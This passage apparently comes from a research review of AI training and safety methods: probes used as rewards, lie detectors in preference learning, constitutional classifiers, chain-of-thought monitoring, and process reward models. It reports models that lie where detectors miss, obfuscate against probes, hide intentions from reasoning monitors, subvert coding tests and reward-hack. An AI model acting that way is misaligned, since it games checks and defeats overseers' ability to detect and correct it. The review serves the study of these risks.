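3. If the estimate is high enough, Gemma looks at the claim again in a separate context. It chooses to keep, retract or correct the claim and writes a suitable response.
4. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections.
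5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

All four probes learned from labels supplied by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web. Prasad and colleagues estimated that scoring the first 300 training steps with Gemini would have cost about $344,000, compared with $3,800 for the probes. The probes do not solve the hard case in ELK, because they learned only from claims that Gemini could check. But they did extract information that Gemma could not put into words. When the researchers picked the best of 256 responses, using the probes gave them a successful one nearly 15 percentage points more often than using Gemma's own written ratings.

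The researchers calculated the reward by multiplying the probe's score by ratings for legibility and relevance, so that gibberish couldn't earn a high reward. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so they also set a target of 60 corrections for every 40 retractions and adjusted a penalty weight to enforce it. This is the Lagrangian method from constrained reinforcement learning, used here to balance two skills instead of limiting harm.

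During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text. The new model could therefore raise its score only by changing what it wrote, not how it represented a false claim internally.

### Where the 58% reduction came from

The full system reduced hallucinations, meaning false claims that the model makes up, by 58%. Prasad and colleagues divided this reduction into three parts:

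| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Seeing corrections in its answer made the model more accurate in the rest of it | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions dealt with false claims | 13 |

The trained model without the probes would give only the 10 points. The 58% reduction also relied on generating 32 versions of each response and using the probes to help choose one, although the reduction was only slightly smaller without this step.

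Placing the corrections in the answer mattered much more. When the researchers kept them separate, the reduction fell to 31%. The untrained Gemma achieved about the same reduction when it had the same monitoring and put its own corrections in the answer. Roughly half of the headline result therefore needed no reinforcement learning.

The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not avoid mistakes by saying less. Its scores on most standard tests barely changed. But the probes still missed 44% of its hallucinations, and the model failed to fix or retract 42% of those they detected.

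Gemini also graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools it had used to label the training data. If Gemini consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the probes would learn the mistake and the evaluation would miss it. The researchers checked samples by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The researchers found no sign that the model had learned to evade the reward probes, which worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original Gemma's. They warned that this could change with more training.

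### A reward model is almost a probe

Labs already train on scores that look much like a probe's. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, writes the score of a typical reward model as

$$r=w_r^\top h_{\text{final}}+b_r,$$

where $h_{\text{final}}$ is the activation after the last layer, $w_r$ a list of weights and $b_r$ a constant. This is the formula for a linear probe on the last layer. The main difference is that engineers usually adjust the whole network when they train a reward model, whereas a probe leaves the network as it was.

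Goodfire's reward probes are especially similar to a reward model, because both use a separate network to read and score a finished text. The probes computed the reward from the internals of the original Gemma, not those of the model being trained. It is therefore hard to argue that every reward from a probe is new and dangerous.

The resemblance doesn't make such rewards safe, since policies also exploit reward models. The risk also depends on the probe's purpose. A reward model scores how good a text is, while a deception probe is supposed to detect what the text conceals. If training makes a reward model unreliable, the lab can train another from new human judgements, but it may have nothing to replace a deception probe.

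### Removing a lesson from the data

Researchers can also use a model's internals to control what it learns without rewarding it for internals that show no problem. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked for unwanted lessons in preference data before training on it. Five of these researchers had also worked on the Goodfire hallucination study.

Researchers ran a sparse autoencoder on the preferred and rejected answers in Dolci, an open dataset, and looked for groups of features that were more active in one than in the other. These differences predicted how the features would change in Llama-3.1-8B after training, with an $R^2$ of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect prediction). The analysis also showed that some of the data rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model scored worse on safety after training.

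One way to remove an unwanted lesson is to subtract it from the reward. Let $s(x,y)$ measure how strongly answer $y$ to prompt $x$ expresses an unwanted trait, such as excessive formatting. The reward becomes $r(x,y)-\lambda s(x,y)$, and the best policy under a KL penalty is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{-\lambda s(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\lambda=\beta$, the correction makes an answer that scores 2 for the trait about 7.4 times less likely relative to one that scores 0.

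To test this and other approaches, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote 5% of the training data to teach traits such as overconfidence or mentioning goblins. Subtracting the trait from the reward greatly reduced it, as did asking for the trait in the training prompt, which gives the model less reason to learn it as a general habit. Deleting the words that expressed the trait worked less well for broad traits such as cheerfulness, which do not depend on a few words.

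Two related methods change the activations during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the direction that represents an unwanted concept, so the model has to learn the task without it. Preventative steering with persona vectors adds the direction for an unwanted trait. Because the added direction already produces the trait, training pushes the parameters less toward producing it. The researchers stop adding the direction after training. Nanda, who worked on concept ablation, has said it works to some extent.

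These methods are probably less likely than a penalty for deception to teach evasion, because the model can usually do its task without the unwanted trait. The exception is subtracting a probe's score from the reward, since the model could learn to express the trait in a way the probe doesn't detect.

### One probe, used in several ways

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) showed that the effect of training with a probe depends heavily on how the probe is used. They worked with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A program can check every answer, so they could see exactly when the probe was wrong. The probe was very good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

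| Use of the probe | Accuracy before or without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 16 finished answers | 54.9% | 67.0% |
| Supplying the whole reward | 57.2% | 32.1% |
| Multiplying the checking program's reward | 58.3% | 61.1% |
| Choosing which half of the attempts to learn from | 58.3% | 59.8% |

When the probe supplied the whole reward, accuracy fell by 25 points during training while the probe's score rose to 0.99. On separate test problems, the accuracy of the model's first answer fell by 31 points. The probe had apparently learned that correct answers often came with orderly reasoning, so the model wrote reasoning that looked orderly but contained incorrect arithmetic.

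The last two uses in the table did not cause a collapse, but their small gains were not statistically significant. In the multiplied version, a wrong answer could receive at most 0.1, however high its probe score was. OpenAI similarly multiplies helpfulness by safety.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also proposed using the probe's scores as the baseline that training subtracts from each reward. For attempt $i$ in a group of $G$, the result would be

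$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}v_j,$$

where $r_i$ is the checking program's reward and $v_j$ is the probe's score for attempt $j$. An attempt's own probe score doesn't affect its result, so the model gains nothing by raising it. This should be safe in theory, but the students never ran the experiment.

Several things could explain the difference from Goodfire's result. Goodfire's reward probes always read the original model, whereas the students regularly switched their probe to the latest version of the model. Goodfire also combined the probe's score with other ratings. The tasks and model sizes differed as well, so the two experiments don't show which of these choices mattered.

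Using a probe only to choose among outputs avoids some of this risk. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou found in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) that fewer than 1% of the numbers in a model's activations were enough to predict whether it would answer correctly. They used related signals to guide a search through possible reasoning steps, without training the model on those signals.

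Probes may also add little when the cheating is easy to see. In July 2026, an independent experimenter trained another 0.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with a faulty checker, which accepted either the right answer or a particular wrong number included in the prompt. The model soon learned to copy the wrong number. A probe detected the copying almost perfectly, but so did a program that compared the answer with the prompt. When the checker also required written steps, the model learned to do the arithmetic honestly, so the experiment never produced the disguised cheating that would have justified a probe.

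### When training produces honesty and when it produces evasion

A probe is most useful when a lie is hard for people to notice. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) simulated labellers who preferred a lie to the truth unless a detector warned them. The detector was a probe trained on the small share of examples with reliable labels. Its warnings affected only the preference labels, on which the researchers then trained Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters.

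In this set-up, a truthful answer was worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies and the model lies at random, the average lie is worth

$$2(1-t)-t=2-3t.$$

Honesty should therefore be the better strategy whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. But when models learned from their own attempts, most of their answers were lies unless the detector caught roughly 70% or more. This is probably because they learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector missed.

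Cundy and Gleave found that honesty became more likely with a more accurate detector, less exploration, and a stronger KL penalty towards an honest reference model. Models trained on a fixed set of answer pairs, which limits exploration, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of detector accuracy, perhaps because they had fewer chances to discover what the detector missed. Many developers of reasoning models have weakened or dropped the KL penalty, so a lab that trained against a lie detector might have to restore it.

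In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) studied coding tasks on which models learned to cheat without being encouraged to deceive. They found that combining strong KL and detector penalties could produce honest models. With weaker penalties, some models evaded the detector.

The model could evade the probe through a change in its activations or in what it wrote. The activations drifted during reinforcement learning whether or not the researchers penalized detected deception. The penalty encouraged only the change in writing. Taufeeque and colleagues show that theory predicts this for this kind of training, because the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely but does not directly adjust the activations to suit the probe.

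A detector can stop working even if nobody trains against it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes in the coding study scored an average of 0.376 on unfamiliar tasks after training that had never penalized the model for triggering them. On that scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

When a probe fails to detect what a model knows, a better probe may still find it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports experiments in which probes fitted only to examples of compliant behaviour failed on a model that had learned to give false answers for reward. Probes fitted to a mixture of compliant and deceptive examples separated true from false perfectly.

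### Should labs keep internals out of training?

Some AI safety researchers call training on internals "the most forbidden technique". They want labs to keep interpretability as a held-out detector, a test that never influences training. Their argument has five premises:

1. Good behaviour in tests is not enough to show that a model is safe, because the model may recognise the test.
2. Internal activity can reveal deception that the model's behaviour hides.
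3. A reward for a clean reading encourages evasion as well as honesty.
4. After such training, a clean reading no longer shows which of the two the model has learned.
5. Labs have no other detector that they can trust to settle the question.

Suppose a lab thinks its new model has a 10% chance of being deceptive. Its detector flags 90% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. If the detector finds nothing, the chance of deception falls to about 1.2%. Now suppose the lab had trained the model against the detector, and that such training makes half of deceptive models honest and teaches the other half to evade the detector. The chance of deception would be 5%, and it would no longer fall if the detector found nothing. Training would have made deception less likely, but the lab would be less able to tell whether the model it was about to release was deceptive.

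Nanda's main reply is that whether training on internals spoils detectors is an empirical question. All training pushes a model towards an imperfect measure of what people want, and labs accept this when the measure is based on behaviour. He sees no principled reason to forbid training on measures based on internals.

He also disputes the fifth premise, because interpretability includes many tools. A model that evades one linear probe might not evade a more complex probe or an activation oracle, and researchers might be able to fit a new probe after training. He worries more about retraining the probe repeatedly during training, since this could teach the model to represent concepts in ways that no probe can read.

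A probe that can be fooled can still be useful in training if the desired behaviour is easier to learn than fooling the probe. This fits the Goodfire result, where Gemma could score well by writing a good correction. It is less reassuring for the lie-detector experiments, where an undetected lie scored higher than the truth.

Nanda also doubts that interpretability is good enough to serve as the final test, because he knows of no lie detector he trusts. If he is right, labs would lose less by training on internals, but they would also have less reason to expect the training to produce honesty. He wants more research on small models and does not expect frontier labs to adopt the technique soon, partly because of the engineering involved.

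Critics answered that training on a model's internals leaves a lab with no deeper level to check. A lab that trains only on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and then its internals. The critics also expect labs to use any profitable technique until someone proves that it causes evasion, and they think labs should instead have to prove that it doesn't before using it.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform AI safety, accepts the argument for today's language models but thinks it might not apply to a different design. He points out that people can feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is suffering. The brain therefore seems to base some of its rewards on its own beliefs, which makes it an example from nature of training on internals.

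Byrnes thinks this can work because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, and updates desires from reward but beliefs from experience. Reward therefore puts no direct pressure on beliefs to become unreadable. Language models lack this separation because the same parameters hold both.

He later added that even this design could fail, because if the system happened to deceive someone without triggering the detector, the reward would still make it more likely to deceive people that way again. The coding experiments showed a similar weakness in language models, and freezing the model that the probe reads, as Goodfire did, doesn't remove it.

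## Which safety methods do labs adopt although they only add cost?

Labs give something up for safety when they keep detectors out of training, run filters that sometimes block paying customers' requests, or hold back models they could sell. These sacrifices are easiest to establish when a lab publishes measurements of them, as Anthropic has done for its Constitutional Classifiers filters.

### The falling price of Constitutional Classifiers

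The filters guard Claude against jailbreaks, especially those seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of rules that, for example, allow a model to explain high-school chemistry but not to help purify restricted chemicals. A model without harmlessness training wrote example conversations covering the rules, and the team used them to train two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads Claude's answer as it appears and cuts it off if the estimated harm passes a threshold.

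These filters raised Claude's refusal rate from 14% to more than 95% on types of jailbreak attempts kept out of training. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Claude refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, but Anthropic found that this increase was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more. To bring the cost down, they used a cascade similar to the one Google tested for Gemini, with a cheap screen in front of an expensive classifier. If the screen costs $c_1$, the second stage $c_2$, and a share $f$ of traffic reaches the second stage, the average cost is

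$$c_1+f\,c_2.$$

In the first cascade, the screen was a model that used about a third as much compute as the second classifier, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. With the second classifier's compute set to $c_2=1$, the average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The team then used a linear probe on Claude's own activations as the screen. Like Gemini's probe, it uses almost no compute, and it passed on only 5.5% of traffic. The average fell to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure.

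The probe has to score an answer before it is finished, but its training labels describe only whole conversations. If a harmful and a harmless conversation open with the same words, ordinary training pushes the probe towards estimating a 50% chance of harm for that opening. The researchers therefore weighted the training error at each token in proportion to $e^{z}$, where $z$ is the probe's score for harm averaged over 16 tokens. The error at a token with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as the error at a token with a score of −3, so the probe can give the opening a low score with almost no increase in training error, even if the conversation is labelled harmful.

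| System | Computing, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attacks | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small model as the screen | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe as the screen | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

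Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system would add roughly 1% to computing if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. The same post reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the version of the older system in the post's table had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The security gain is also uncertain, since the final system's result is based on a single serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. The reduction in computing overhead is large enough that these doubts do not matter.

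Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the original system's cost had limited how widely it could be deployed. By June 2026, Anthropic had put blocking classifiers for chemical and biological harm on all its recent frontier models. For Fable 5 it added classifiers for cybersecurity, for further biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and for work that would speed up frontier AI development. Five classifiers that each added 23.7% would more than double the cost of running a model, whereas five that each added 1% would raise it by about 5%. The lower cost probably made this expansion easier, though the models had also become more dangerous. Even a lab with no interest in safety would want the classifier against copying, because it protects the lab's product.

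OpenAI's monitoring also starts with a stage that takes little compute, in which classifiers read activations at every token, but its total overhead is roughly 20%. In the later stages, automated investigators examine an agent's reasoning and its full sequence of actions. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

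### Taking knowledge out of the model

Classifiers leave the dangerous knowledge inside the model, where a determined attacker may still reach it. Data filtering removes documents on subjects such as weapons before pretraining to keep that knowledge out of the model. But then nobody can use the knowledge, including the people who need it to develop vaccines. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason. A lab that wanted one model for the public and another for a vetted biosecurity laboratory would have to train both from scratch.

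*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method intended to produce models with and without sensitive knowledge from a single training run. GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer for each sensitive subject. Ordinary text trains the model in the usual way. When the model trains on virology texts, it can use its general knowledge to predict the next word, but only the virology module changes. Deleting that module afterwards removes most of what the model learned from those texts. Since each module can be kept or deleted, one training run with four modules yields 16 versions of the model.

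The researchers, most of them at the company AE Studio, tested GRAM at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At every size, it performed about as well as training separate models on filtered data. Restoring the knowledge with further training was also about as hard for an attacker as it was with those separate models. GRAM did not reduce general performance in the main tests, but *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports that it can at some settings, when modules activated at random during training interfere with the rest of the network.

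These tests measured how well the models predicted text, which is quite different from the work customers pay for. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. It also describes its filtering of weapons information as earlier research. The Mythos 5 system card lists filtering among Anthropic's data-cleaning methods, but that could mean little more than removing low-quality text. On this evidence, both methods are still research.

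### Dangerous-capability tests and restricted release

Before releasing a model, labs test whether it could help someone cause a catastrophe. For Mythos 5, Anthropic recruited five three-person teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models, to plan a biological attack as a paper exercise. Ten chemists worked on a separate trial, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Much of the testing used a version of the model without harmlessness training. These trials take up scarce expert time, and their results can lead to larger costs for the lab than the trials themselves.

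In one exercise, pairs of biologists and language-model experts had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered rice disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in plant disease beat all three pairs that had one. Graders estimated the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to develop new kinds of weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The company therefore restricted frontier biology research in the public version.

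Fable 5, the public version, has the same parameters as Mythos 5, which is available only to vetted partners. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app notifies the user. On cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8. Most customers therefore lose nearly all of the new model's advantage in cybersecurity.

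Anthropic says it chose broad coverage over precision in Fable 5's filters so that it could launch the model sooner, accepting more refusals of harmless requests. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that its safety requirements slow its releases, but there is no figure for the lost sales to compare with the cost of a classifier.

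### Why labs avoid training on written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. A second model can read it for signs of cheating. Labs could use the second model's verdict as a reward, but they try not to.

In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI gave a coding agent partly finished programs and told it to make every test pass. A monitor that could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions was very good at catching attempts to subvert the tests. But when OpenAI also trained an agent with such a monitor's judgments as part of the reward, some of the cheating continued and the agent learned to hide its intentions, which made its reasoning less useful to the monitor.

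Labs that don't let graders see a model's reasoning give up a useful training signal. A grader that saw the reasoning could have withheld the reward when Claude Opus 5 guessed the answer to the cube puzzle and invented an analysis afterwards. The loss is hard to measure because the training never took place. Abstaining also has some value for the product, since it helps keep reasoning readable, and engineers can use readable reasoning to find faults before customers do. An example of such a fault is the two ways of cheating that OpenAI's agent discovered during training, which worked in nearly all of its environments.

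Both leading labs have accidentally broken the rule against exposing a model's reasoning to the reward function during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A different error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning on a much smaller scale. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to protect it.

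Redwood, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, guessed that a process to catch most such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. If that is roughly right, the process needed little work and Anthropic gave it a low priority. Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on readable reasoning, and that the company seems to take more care over the safeguards it does rely on.

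At the time, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect training in which graders saw a model's reasoning, scanned its earlier runs, and found that this had happened with some recent models. It concluded that the effect was unlikely to be substantial. It found no clear difference in the scores the graders gave, and a general measure of how well monitors could read the models had stayed fairly constant.

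Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra worry about deploying the affected models. Some worry remains because frontier training runs are so large. The affected grader scored only 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but that may still be more training than most published experiments use. Weak training pressure could also suppress rare but important admissions without changing the average score.

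Even following the rule perfectly might not keep a model's reasoning honest. Training on final answers can change how a model reasons, and a new model can pick up habits from older models' outputs. Redwood thinks either effect could matter more than the accidental exposure, and warns against concentrating too much on this one rule. The rule is still worth keeping because it takes little effort to enforce, but labs also need to check whether the reasoning remains informative. OpenAI now does this during training and before deployment.

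### What keeps labs paying?

Anthropic built the first Constitutional Classifiers to meet commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks. Under that policy, Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It therefore uses real-time classifiers, controls on who can be exempt from them, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and protection against theft of the model.

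However, a company can rewrite its own framework. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy and dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. It kept the classifiers and extended them four months later. The pledge could have cost far more than the classifiers, which suggests that safeguards last longer when they are cheap. Anthropic still paused some training that summer, after its models had broken into other companies' systems.

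Companies can also deliver less than they publicly promised. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise of independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Two months later, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months, partly to assess whether the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that they have less access than Altman pledged.

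Companies can't revise the law so easily. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. It covers severe risks from released models and, in some cases, the risk that a model used internally might get around human oversight. These legal duties make it harder to abandon risk assessment. They explain less about choices made during training, such as what a grader may read, and OpenAI says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

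In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter rule for training, under which no frontier reinforcement learning run could continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power to show that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration, and because it sets the standard itself, it can also decide that it has met it.

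Other pressures are harder to trace. A lab whose agent breaks into another company could face a lawsuit, which gives it a reason to pay for containment regardless of its values. Customers create pressure both for and against safety methods, because they want reliable agents but dislike refusals. Staff also influence what a lab adopts. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, gave high-level guidance on the 2026 classifiers, and people with that background are likely to defend safety spending inside a company. These examples don't show how much each pressure contributes, and a lab under several at once has little reason to find out.

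### Safeguards as the price of release

One objection is that these methods earn back their cost. Anthropic says the new classifiers "enable us to safely release" Fable 5 for general use, so without them it would have been able to sell only to the vetted partners for Mythos 5. On this view, an overhead of a few per cent is an ordinary business expense.

GRAM might eventually do the same for open-weights models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A developer could delete the dangerous modules before release and publish a model it would otherwise have withheld. AE Studio (2026), which has an interest in promoting the method, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited this research as promising for that purpose.

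The classifiers do bring in revenue, but only because the lab has already ruled out releasing Mythos 5 without them. A lab with no interest in safety, and under no outside pressure, would sell the model to everyone without classifiers and save what they cost. They therefore remain cost-only under the definition used here.

A lab that keeps a safeguard has a strong commercial reason to make it cheaper and more precise. Every harmless request that a filter blocks makes the service worse for a paying customer. Anthropic had this kind of reason to develop its probe cascade, which costs about a fortieth as much to run as the single classifier it replaced.

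## Does supplying a training signal explain which methods were absorbed?

An RLHF reward model and Anthropic's classifiers both score what Claude writes, but only the reward model became a capability technique. A method can therefore produce a score that an optimiser could increase and still not be absorbed. If training signals explain absorption, the signal has to meet further conditions.

### Four conditions

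The hypothesis is easier to test when it lists those conditions. It then holds that labs absorb a safety method when:

1. the method gives a score to outputs that the model has sampled;
2. each score costs little;
3. the score is higher when an output serves users better;
4. the score stays valid while training pushes it up.

Evidence against the hypothesis would be a method that labs ignored even though it met all four conditions, or one that they absorbed even though it failed a condition.

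Parts of the idea are older. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum post, described an alignment technique that would improve capabilities so clearly that anyone trying to build advanced AI would have to use it, and gave RLHF as an early, imperfect example. The closest published match to the conditions themselves is *The Verification Horizon* (2026), though it is about designing rewards, not explaining what happened to safety research. In it, the Qwen team, which develops Alibaba's language models, asks that rewards for coding agents be scalable, faithful to what the user wants, and robust to optimisation. The team thinks most rewards manage only two of these. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but check little of what a user wants. A language model acting as judge is scalable and faithful, but a stronger model learns to exploit it. Human experts are faithful and robust but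 too slow to scale.

The table applies the four conditions to the main methods discussed so far, and to debate. The entries are judgements based on published experiments, and for some the opposite judgement would also be reasonable.

| Method | Scores outputs? | Cheap? | Higher when users benefit? | Valid under optimisation? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF reward models | Yes | Yes | Yes | For a limited time | Absorbed |
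| AI feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes | For a limited time | Absorbed |
| Self-critique | Indirectly, through revised answers | Yes | Yes | Little tested | Probably absorbed |
| Repaired graders and environments | They correct an existing score | Varies | Yes | Until the next exploit | Absorbed |
| KL penalty | Only for distance from a reference model | Yes | No | Not applicable | Absorbed, now less common |
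| Safety grade multiplied by helpfulness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Close to absorbed |
| Cost limits | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Marginal |
| Impact measures | Yes | No | No | Untested on language models | Not taken up |
| Quantilization | No | Unclear | No | Limits harm by design | Not taken up |
| Process reward models | Yes | No | Yes | Weakly | Mostly research |
| Debate | Yes | No | Yes, in mathematics | With limits on the critic | Research |
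| ELK methods | Not reliably where labels are missing | Yes | Unknown | No | Research |
| Sparse autoencoders | Not in current use | Varies | No | Not applicable | Research and audits |
| Misuse probes and classifiers | Yes | Yes | No | Labs don't train on them | Cost-only |
| Probes used as rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes, for factual claims | In some experiments | Research |
| Monitors of written reasoning | Yes | Fairly | Partly | No | Mostly kept out of training |

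### Where the hypothesis fits badly

The KL penalty is the clearest exception. A model trained on it alone would learn nothing, but labs adopted it as a stabiliser. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a very weak version to train its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the penalty had a weight of 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow the model's drift but did not limit how far it could move from its starting point.

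Repairing a faulty grader doesn't supply a new score either. A method can evidently become routine because it improves an existing signal, but the hypothesis applies only to methods that could supply the reward themselves.

RLHF meets the fourth condition only for a limited amount of training. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Evidently, a signal only has to withstand enough optimisation to improve the model.

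Cost limits did worse than OpenAI's safety grader, although both measure harm. A bland refusal can satisfy a cost model, but it earns little when the reward multiplies safety by helpfulness. The conditions therefore apply to the whole reward, and a lab can sometimes meet them by combining a safety score that fails on its own with another score.

The evidence from monitors of written reasoning is harder to interpret. These monitors failed the fourth condition in OpenAI's experiment, but a lab that cared only about the training signal might still train on one until it stopped helping. OpenAI and Anthropic try not to train on them at all. DeepSeek, by contrast, applied R1's harmlessness reward to the reasoning as well as the final answer, though its helpfulness reward covered only the final answer. It also rewarded reasoning that stayed in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read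 but the model slightly worse at the tasks.

### Process reward models

The verifier in "Let's Verify Step by Step" was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues expected that its "negative alignment tax" could lead more developers to adopt it. The method is a useful test because it had a safety motive and good early results, so it should have done well if a promising signal were enough.

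DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts for three reasons. First, individual steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, checking whether a step is correct is difficult because automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps. Third, the policy learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining that model takes more computing and complicates the rest of the training process. DeepSeek found the models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but thought their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was small compared with the extra computing.

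The team instead used a simple reward to train R1-Zero, an earlier version of the model. A program checked the final answer and the format, and nothing scored the reasoning. Accuracy on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team left the reasoning unconstrained because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. Lightman and colleagues, by contrast, had wanted to reward reasoning that people endorse.

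This result fits the hypothesis, since process reward models fail on cost and validity, but it is one company's experience. The account gives no figures for the comparison, and DeepSeek said the result did not mean the approach could never work. *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (2024) had reported better results from training a model called Doubao-Lite to write programs. Step rewards helped with answers longer than 100 tokens but made little difference or did slight harm with shorter ones. This makes sense because a single verdict at the end provides less information about a long answer than about a short one.

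Process reward models may also have lost some of their value for ranking answers. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that using an outside process reward model to choose among answers from R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, worked no better than taking a majority vote. The two models did better when they judged their own answers.

### Step-level rewards in 2026

Agents have revived interest in scoring individual steps, because a single score after hours of work gives a model little to learn from. But scoring steps also takes more computation on long tasks. One standard method estimates the value of a step by letting the model finish the task several times from that point and counting the successes. Scoring a single 50-step attempt with eight continuations per step would require 400 further partial attempts. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) calls this impractical for long coding tasks.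 It also finds that models trained to predict the value directly can become unreliable when the agent or the software around it changes.

Researchers have responded by making step scores easier to produce or harder to exploit. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from final-answer labels and keeps updating its reward model during training. *ARCO* (2026) trains a model to write and apply a separate rubric for each step, and updates that model together with the agent. Another survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), advises developers who train directly on step scores to bound or normalise them, or to combine them with a check of the outcome.

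A small example shows why bounding helps. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and the steps add a score between 0 and 1 multiplied by a weight $w$. A wrong answer with perfect-looking steps earns $w$, and a correct answer with the worst steps earns 1, so a wrong answer can outscore a correct one if $w$ is 2 but not if $w$ is below 1.

Posterior-GRPO goes further and counts the quality of the reasoning only when the final program is correct, so a wrong program gets no reward for an orderly explanation. This keeps the score valid but makes it unusable on problems where every attempt fails, which is where a step-level signal would have helped most.

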